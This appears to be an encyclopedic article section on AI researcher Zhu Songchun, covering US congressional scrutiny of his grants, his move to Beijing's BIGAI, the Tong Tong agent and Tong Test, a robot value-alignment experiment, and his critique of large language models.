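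- information about Zhu's research and grants;
- their policies on oversight and conflicts of interest;
- details of any researchers at UCLA, or with NSF or Pentagon funding, who were living in China or had ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

The last request covered much more than Zhu. The chairs justified the inquiry partly by citing Zhu's statements about the strategic importance of AI, including a comparison with the race for the atomic bomb.

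The chairs blurred the difference between research grants and payments to Zhu. They wrote that agencies had ignored warning signs while "awarding Mr. Zhu $30 million in grants", whereas *Newsweek* had described grants for research that Zhu led. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's headline was "E&C, China Select Committees Launch Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams Funneled to CCP ...".

When The Washington Times asked about the inquiry, UCLA did not respond and the Pentagon said it would answer Congress directly. Rebecca Keiser, the NSF's chief of research security strategy and policy, said the agency could now identify talent programme memberships that researchers had not disclosed, and worked with its inspector general on such cases. Keiser did not say whether Zhu's was one of them. Neither the committees' announcements nor the articles by The Washington Times and McKenzie include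 a reply from Zhu.

### Stoff's testimony

Stoff raised Zhu's case in Congress twice in early 2025. *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff* (2025), for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 January, includes a "Former UCLA Professor" among its examples. On 5 March, Stoff described Zhu's case to the House Science subcommittee.

Stoff made two allegations of misconduct to the House. He said that Zhu had probably failed to disclose Chinese support and affiliations in US grant applications, and that Zhu "appeared to divert" federally funded research to companies he had founded in the US and China. Stoff also objected that the Pentagon had in effect trained former members of the UCLA laboratory who now lead research in China with military and surveillance applications.

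Stoff called the disclosure failures "suspected" and wrote that Zhu's activities "may have violated federal grant rules". He acknowledged that Zhu might not have broken any law and that a criminal investigation might not have been warranted. But he thought the Chinese appointments would still have created serious conflicts of interest, and that inspectors general could have used civil or administrative measures to cut off the funding.

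The charge about the companies is less developed than the complaint about former students. Stoff did not name a company, a product or a grant, and universities often encourage professors to turn federally funded research into businesses. Showing wrongdoing would require knowing who owned the inventions and what UCLA had approved. The complaint about former students does not depend on misconduct by Zhu, since the US admitted them and much of the research they worked on was published openly.

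Stoff said that in 2019 he gave the Pentagon's counterintelligence staff and senior leaders extensive information about Zhu, and that they appeared to take no action before he left government in 2021. If so, the Pentagon had a warning about two years before the Navy made the $1.2 million in awards.

### The rules on talent programmes

Throughout Zhu's time at UCLA, no general rule barred professors with federal grants from joining Chinese talent programmes, and most agencies did not restrict research with Chinese partners. A presidential directive from the 1980s leaves openly published basic and applied research unrestricted unless national security requires classification. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recorded that its analyst William Hannas told *Newsweek*: "we don't embargo basic science in any field". Congress did restrict NASA's research with Chinese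 partners in 2011, but NASA was not among the main funders of Zhu's work.

Grant applicants had to disclose their other current and pending research support. Joining the Thousand Talents Plan in 2010 was therefore allowed in itself, but hiding support from it could have broken the terms of a grant.

The stricter rules came as Zhu was leaving UCLA or afterwards, and the later bans did not apply to the grants he led there. Congress began to take serious interest in talent programmes in 2019. In January 2021, four months after Zhu left, a presidential memorandum called for more uniform disclosure, including of talent programmes, and required institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run security programmes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred agencies from funding members of "malign" talent programmes, effective August 2024. A defence law for 2025 made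 universities ineligible for Pentagon money for fundamental research if they collaborate with certain Chinese institutions.

The dispute over Zhu's conduct is therefore largely about what he told UCLA and the agencies in the grant paperwork. Neither House committee appears to have published findings on this by December 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP later published *Fox in the Henhouse*, a general report on Pentagon-funded research with China. It identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners, more than 700 of them with institutions tied to China's defence sector. Those papers date from well after Zhu's departure.

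## The move to Beijing: Peking University, Tsinghua and BIGAI since 2020

In September 2020 Peking University announced that Zhu had joined to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to SCMP's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*, the university was also working with the city of Beijing, the central government and other Chinese universities to set up a separate research institute with Zhu's help. This became BIGAI, which Zhu has directed from the start. He also holds chair professorships at Peking University and neighbouring Tsinghua University.

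BIGAI is a non-profit institute backed by the Beijing government, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education. It occupies a former computer market in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district. According to BIGAI's brochure of July 2026, professors and their students do exploratory research at the universities, BIGAI combines the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with companies turn those systems into products.

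This arrangement suits Zhu's plan to build a single system with common sense, which would be hard to do in a university laboratory whose students leave every few years. In a letter printed in the brochure, Zhu gives other reasons for returning after 28 years in the US. He cites government support, Beijing's concentration of AI researchers and the quality of its students, and he hopes to express traditional Chinese ideas in mathematical models of AI. Zhu is addressing possible recruits, so he presents the move as an opportunity. He does not mention the growing American scrutiny of scientists' ties to China, and whether that played a part is unclear from the letter.

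### The general AI class and Zhu's current posts

In 2021 Zhu set up an undergraduate class in general AI, the 通班 (*Tong ban*), at Peking University and Tsinghua. The character 通, which appears in the names of most BIGAI projects, comes from the Chinese word for "general-purpose". The two universities run the class together but award different degrees. Peking University combines the sciences with the humanities and awards a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence. Tsinghua teaches its students in the automation department, with an emphasis on control theory, and awards an engineering degree. Students from both can do research at BIGAI.

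According to IT之家, Zhu said in July 2026 that he once had to persuade students to join the class, but that it now attracts some of the country's highest scorers in the university entrance examination. He also argued that AI needs humanities students because building general AI requires an understanding of what a person is. A doctoral programme followed the class in 2023. Each student has one supervisor at BIGAI and another at a partner university. The programme's stated aim is to overcome the limits of the "big data" approach, so it trains researchers for Zhu's side of an unresolved scientific dispute.

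Peking University founded its School of Intelligence Science and Technology in 2021, with Zhu as its first dean. The July 2026 brochure lists him as dean of the school, director of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, director of BIGAI and chair professor at both universities. Since 2023 he has also headed a national key laboratory for general AI that BIGAI and Peking University run jointly. He sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), China's top political advisory body. *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构* (王, 2026) still named him as BIGAI's director on 12 November 2026.

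### Tong Tong and the Tong Test

In January 2024 the institute introduced its best-known product, Tong Tong (通通), a virtual girl in a simulated world. BIGAI built her with an operating system called TongOS, a programming language called TongPL and a simulator called TongSim, which models physical and causal relations between objects so that an agent can practise tasks in it.

Zhu's group describes such an agent with three letters. *C* is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. *U* covers the agent's abilities and its knowledge of how the world and society work. *V* is a value function, which represents the agent's preferences. For example, an agent whose value function favours tidiness might detect a crooked picture, set itself the task of straightening it because that would improve the room, and then use *U* to work out that it needs a stool to reach. The software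 combines neural networks with probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic.

The institute devised the Tong Test to grade agents of this kind, modeling it on developmental tests for infants. The test places an agent in changing physical and social situations and assesses five abilities: vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. It also assesses values, from bodily needs up to social values, and rates the agent from level 1 to level 5. Zhu expects a general AI to take on an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself, and make decisions driven by its own values.

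The test has a clear advantage over the Turing test, which measures only whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. An agent cannot rely on conversation alone to complete a task that requires it to fetch something or notice that someone needs help. But the scale also assumes Zhu's theory that general intelligence requires a system to have wishes of its own. A researcher who disagrees would have no reason to make values half of the assessment.

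BIGAI at first compared Tong Tong to a child of three or four, and in April 2024 raised this to five or six. Version 3.0 appeared in March 2026 with improvements in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence, but Zhu still gave the age as five to six in a June 2026 article for China Science Daily. The comparison comes from BIGAI's own tests, which an age summarizes only loosely. A five-year-old copes with unfamiliar kitchens, other children and half-understood jokes, while the designers of a simulator decide which objects exist and how they behave.

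The institute has since extended the work to robots and social simulation. TongBrain, also from March 2026, is meant to give robots the same kind of perception, reasoning and control in the real world. A "large-scale social simulator" fills a virtual copy of a real urban district with agents, using data on about a million people. Zhu said that officials had used it to help relieve traffic jams and plan evacuations.

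BIGAI also sells "industry agents" in more than 20 fields. One uses sound to detect leaks of molten aluminium in six processing plants and, according to the brochure, correctly identifies over 90 per cent of them. That may well be useful, but it is the sort of narrow task, judged by a single score, that Zhu has criticised since 2017. The commercial products do little to test whether his approach leads to general intelligence.

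### Teaching robots a user's priorities

Zhu's group had begun at UCLA to study how to make sure that an agent acts on the right values. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2022) tested whether robots could learn a person's priorities during a task, and whether the person could tell what the robots had learned. Zhu was the senior author, and the team came from UCLA, the University of California, San Diego, BIGAI and Peking University.

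They built a computer game in which one human commander directs three robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, from the bottom right corner to the top left. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. These conflict, since a detour to pick up gold takes time. At the start the game shows the commander, but not the scouts, a percentage weight for each goal. The weights add up to 100.

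In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts use the answers to revise their estimate of the weights and then move. They may propose only once per round, because otherwise they could keep asking until the commander said yes, and would in effect be under remote control.

The scouts draw two kinds of information from an answer. The first is its literal meaning: a commander is more likely to accept a plan that serves the true weights. Yuan and colleagues modelled this with a standard rule known as Boltzmann rationality, which in general form is

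$$P(a\mid w)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,U(a,w)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,U(a',w)\}}$$

Here $a$ is the commander's answer, $w$ is the set of weights, and $U(a,w)$ is how well the answer fits those weights. $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the better answer. The sum is over all possible answers, and three proposals allow $2^3=8$ of them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a scout makes a single proposal, to take a short route that passes some gold without collecting it. If the commander cares mostly about time, accepting is worth 2 points more than rejecting. If the commander cares mostly about gold, accepting is worth 1 point less than rejecting. With $\beta=1$, the probability of acceptance is $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 0.88$ in the first case and $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+1)\approx 0.27$ in the second. Acceptance is about 3.3 times as likely if the commander cares mostly about time, so after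 an acceptance the scouts shift their estimate of the commander's priorities towards time.

The second kind of information comes from the answers the commander could have given but did not. People who know they are teaching tend to choose the most instructive reply. The scouts assume the commander does this, so they treat an answer as more probable if it would move their estimate closer to the true weights than the alternatives would. This lets them learn from a few rounds, whereas methods that infer goals from demonstrations usually need much more data.

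The scouts also explain their reasoning. A program tracks which parts the commander is probably following, leaves out repetition and adjusts the explanations to the commander's satisfaction ratings. To test how much this helped, Yuan and colleagues divided 135 participants into three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a sentence on each plan's main benefit, such as saving time. The third got a full explanation, including the plan's drawbacks and the changes in the scouts' estimated weights.

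They measured agreement using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the goals are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Group | Scouts' ranking compared with the true one | Participants' grasp of the scouts' priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No improvement during the game |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | Improved, and levelled off at 75% of the game |
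| Full explanations | 0.5 | Improved most, and levelled off at 50% |

All the scouts used the same learning method, so the difference in the second column must come from the participants. Those who knew why a scout wanted to take a route gave it more informative answers. A brief explanation was enough, as the gap between 0.4 and 0.5 was not statistically significant. The longer explanations did help people understand the scouts, but they had no measurable effect on trust in any group, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination and could hardly make a disastrous mistake.

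BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) reports that the robots aligned with the user's values as early as a quarter of the way into the game, by which point their estimates had settled, but well short of perfect agreement. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.5 means that the robots put about three in four pairs of goals in the right order, compared with half by guessing.

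The problem was also much simpler than learning human values in general. Planning the routes was hard, as the researchers estimated that the game had more possible courses of play than chess, but the scouts only had to learn four weights on a list of goals they already knew. Participants followed weights the game assigned and had no reason to change their minds or hide what they wanted. The experiment's firmest result is that robots get better instructions when they give reasons. Yuan and colleagues left for later work the question of whether better alignment improves task performance.

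Zhu and other researchers at Peking University and elsewhere also wrote *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of methods for making AI act in line with human intentions and values. It covers large language models and the sort of interactive learning that the scouts use. BIGAI has since set up a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and standards with partner institutions. In 2024 the laboratory took part in a cyber-defence exercise run by the Ministry of Public Security, where it used a platform that attacks large models to test their security.

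### The argument for a Chinese route to AGI

Zhu joined the CPPCC in 2023. At its March session, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he proposed that China pursue AGI as it had once pursued "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave the country nuclear weapons and put its first satellite into orbit in 1970. The CPPCC advises the government and cannot make law, so the proposal was a call for priority and money. The analogy is imperfect because nobody had built AGI and researchers did not agree on what would count as AGI, whereas Chinese weapons scientists knew that a bomb was possible, since other countries had exploded one, and what would count as success was clear.

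By January 2025 Zhu had shifted his emphasis from resources to ideas. In an interview with Economic View, an outlet of the state-run China News Service, he described the competition over general AI as a struggle for "control of the narrative". He argued that the US had persuaded other countries that AI depends on huge amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips, which only American companies could afford. In his account, investors elsewhere then lost confidence and capital flowed to the US, which made the claim come true. Zhu blamed the same way of thinking for China's "battle of the hundred models" in 2023, when companies rushed out similar language models. He wanted China to explore several routes at once, including "small data, big task".

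Events soon supported half of Zhu's argument. Nine days after the forum where he spoke, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and had needed far less computing power than many investors thought necessary. American chip shares fell sharply. The supposed barrier was lower than claimed, but DeepSeek overcame it with a large language model, the technology Zhu wanted China to stop copying.

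Zhu made the case most fully on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the published text of the speech, he attributes the American boom to a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. Companies need funds, investors need a story and the government needs an advantage over China, and the promise of AGI serves all three. Zhu expects the bubble to burst but thinks the US will still gain from it, because the data centres, power stations and researchers will remain there. He compares it to the internet bubble of 1999, which left behind the fibre-optic cables that American technology companies used for the next 20 years.

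This is a more careful argument than calling AI a fraud, but it also means that the word "bubble" supports Zhu's case less than he needs. Technology shares did fall in the summer of 2026, but share prices show whether investors have paid too much, and the internet transformed the economy after its own crash. Zhu drew this distinction himself when he told Tencent Technology that large models can be useful without being a route to AGI. The companies that make them could also be overvalued and still be pursuing the right route to AGI.

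Zhu argues that China needs more original research in AGI. According to 新京报's *直击WAIC｜朱松纯：中国要走出一条自主AGI发展之路* (2026), he said that Americans put forward concepts and Chinese researchers explain them. He divided innovation in AGI into five layers (philosophy, mathematical framework, models, algorithms and execution) and argued that China works too much on the last layers. For the philosophical layer, he draws on Chinese thought about 心 (*xin*), the heart or mind, as the source of action.

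BIGAI's own companies also use the kind of marketing that Zhu criticises. The brochure promotes an AGI chip project as a chance to create the next technology giant worth a trillion, and calls one robotics company's work more advanced than that of Fei-Fei Li's team. In November 2026 the chip start-up 通芯智能, which Zhu initiated, raised several hundred million yuan from BIGAI and other investors. 王 reported that most of the money is for design work needed before any chip is made. The planned chips are also supposed to run large models in data centres, so the company will not depend on Zhu being right about those models.

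### Large models and Zhu's definition of intelligence

Since the release of ChatGPT, Zhu has argued that large language models will not lead to AGI. In the Tencent interview he compared scaling them up to giving piles of exam papers in advance to a student, who may then score well without acquiring general ability. In his view, the models learn statistical relations between words, and they cannot cope reliably with new situations without goals of their own, a stable picture of the world and an understanding of causes.

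The examination comparison fits badly with what the models did in the following months. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions, along with a version that a proof checker can verify. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Neither proof was in any collection of past papers. Models also often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires planning, checking their work and recovering from mistakes.

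Zhu also said at the conference that large models fail completely at social intelligence, including reading other people's intentions and hints. That claim was already too strong in 2024, when Strachan and colleagues found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising indirect requests and false beliefs, though it did worse at noticing a faux pas.

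Zhu gave the speech before the two proofs, but the definition of intelligence in it suggests how he would answer. He defines intelligence as subjective and internal: a system of values drives an agent to explore and create, whereas a model passively fits data from outside. On this view, who wanted the conjecture solved matters more than how hard it was. Mathematicians had posed the problem and decided that it was important, and a company set its model to work on it. The model would then be an extraordinary instrument that meets at most the first of Zhu's three conditions, since it neither found the task nor cared about the result. This is consistent with Zhu's forecast at the conference that within five to ten years AI would approach or surpass people in scientific analysis, and that judging what is worth doing would remain the human contribution.

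There is some evidence for such a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and fail to identify which findings mattered. But these are problems of judgement, which better training may improve without changing the architecture.

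A harder problem for Zhu's answer is that Tong Tong's values also came from outside. Researchers at BIGAI wrote her value function, much as companies train large models to prefer certain behaviour. If values supplied by designers cannot count as a machine's own, Tong Tong fails the definition too, and if they can, it is not obvious why only one of these methods should qualify. Zhu could reply that her values are explicit and generate tasks without a prompt, while a language model's preferences are spread across billions of parameters and take effect only when a user prompts it. This is a real difference in design, and it may make an agent easier to inspect. Whether it also makes an agent more capable has to be tested, and Zhu accepts that a new architecture must be judged on open tests of reasoning, long-term planning, social interaction and transfer to new settings. The obvious systems to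 compare it with would be the large models of late 2026.
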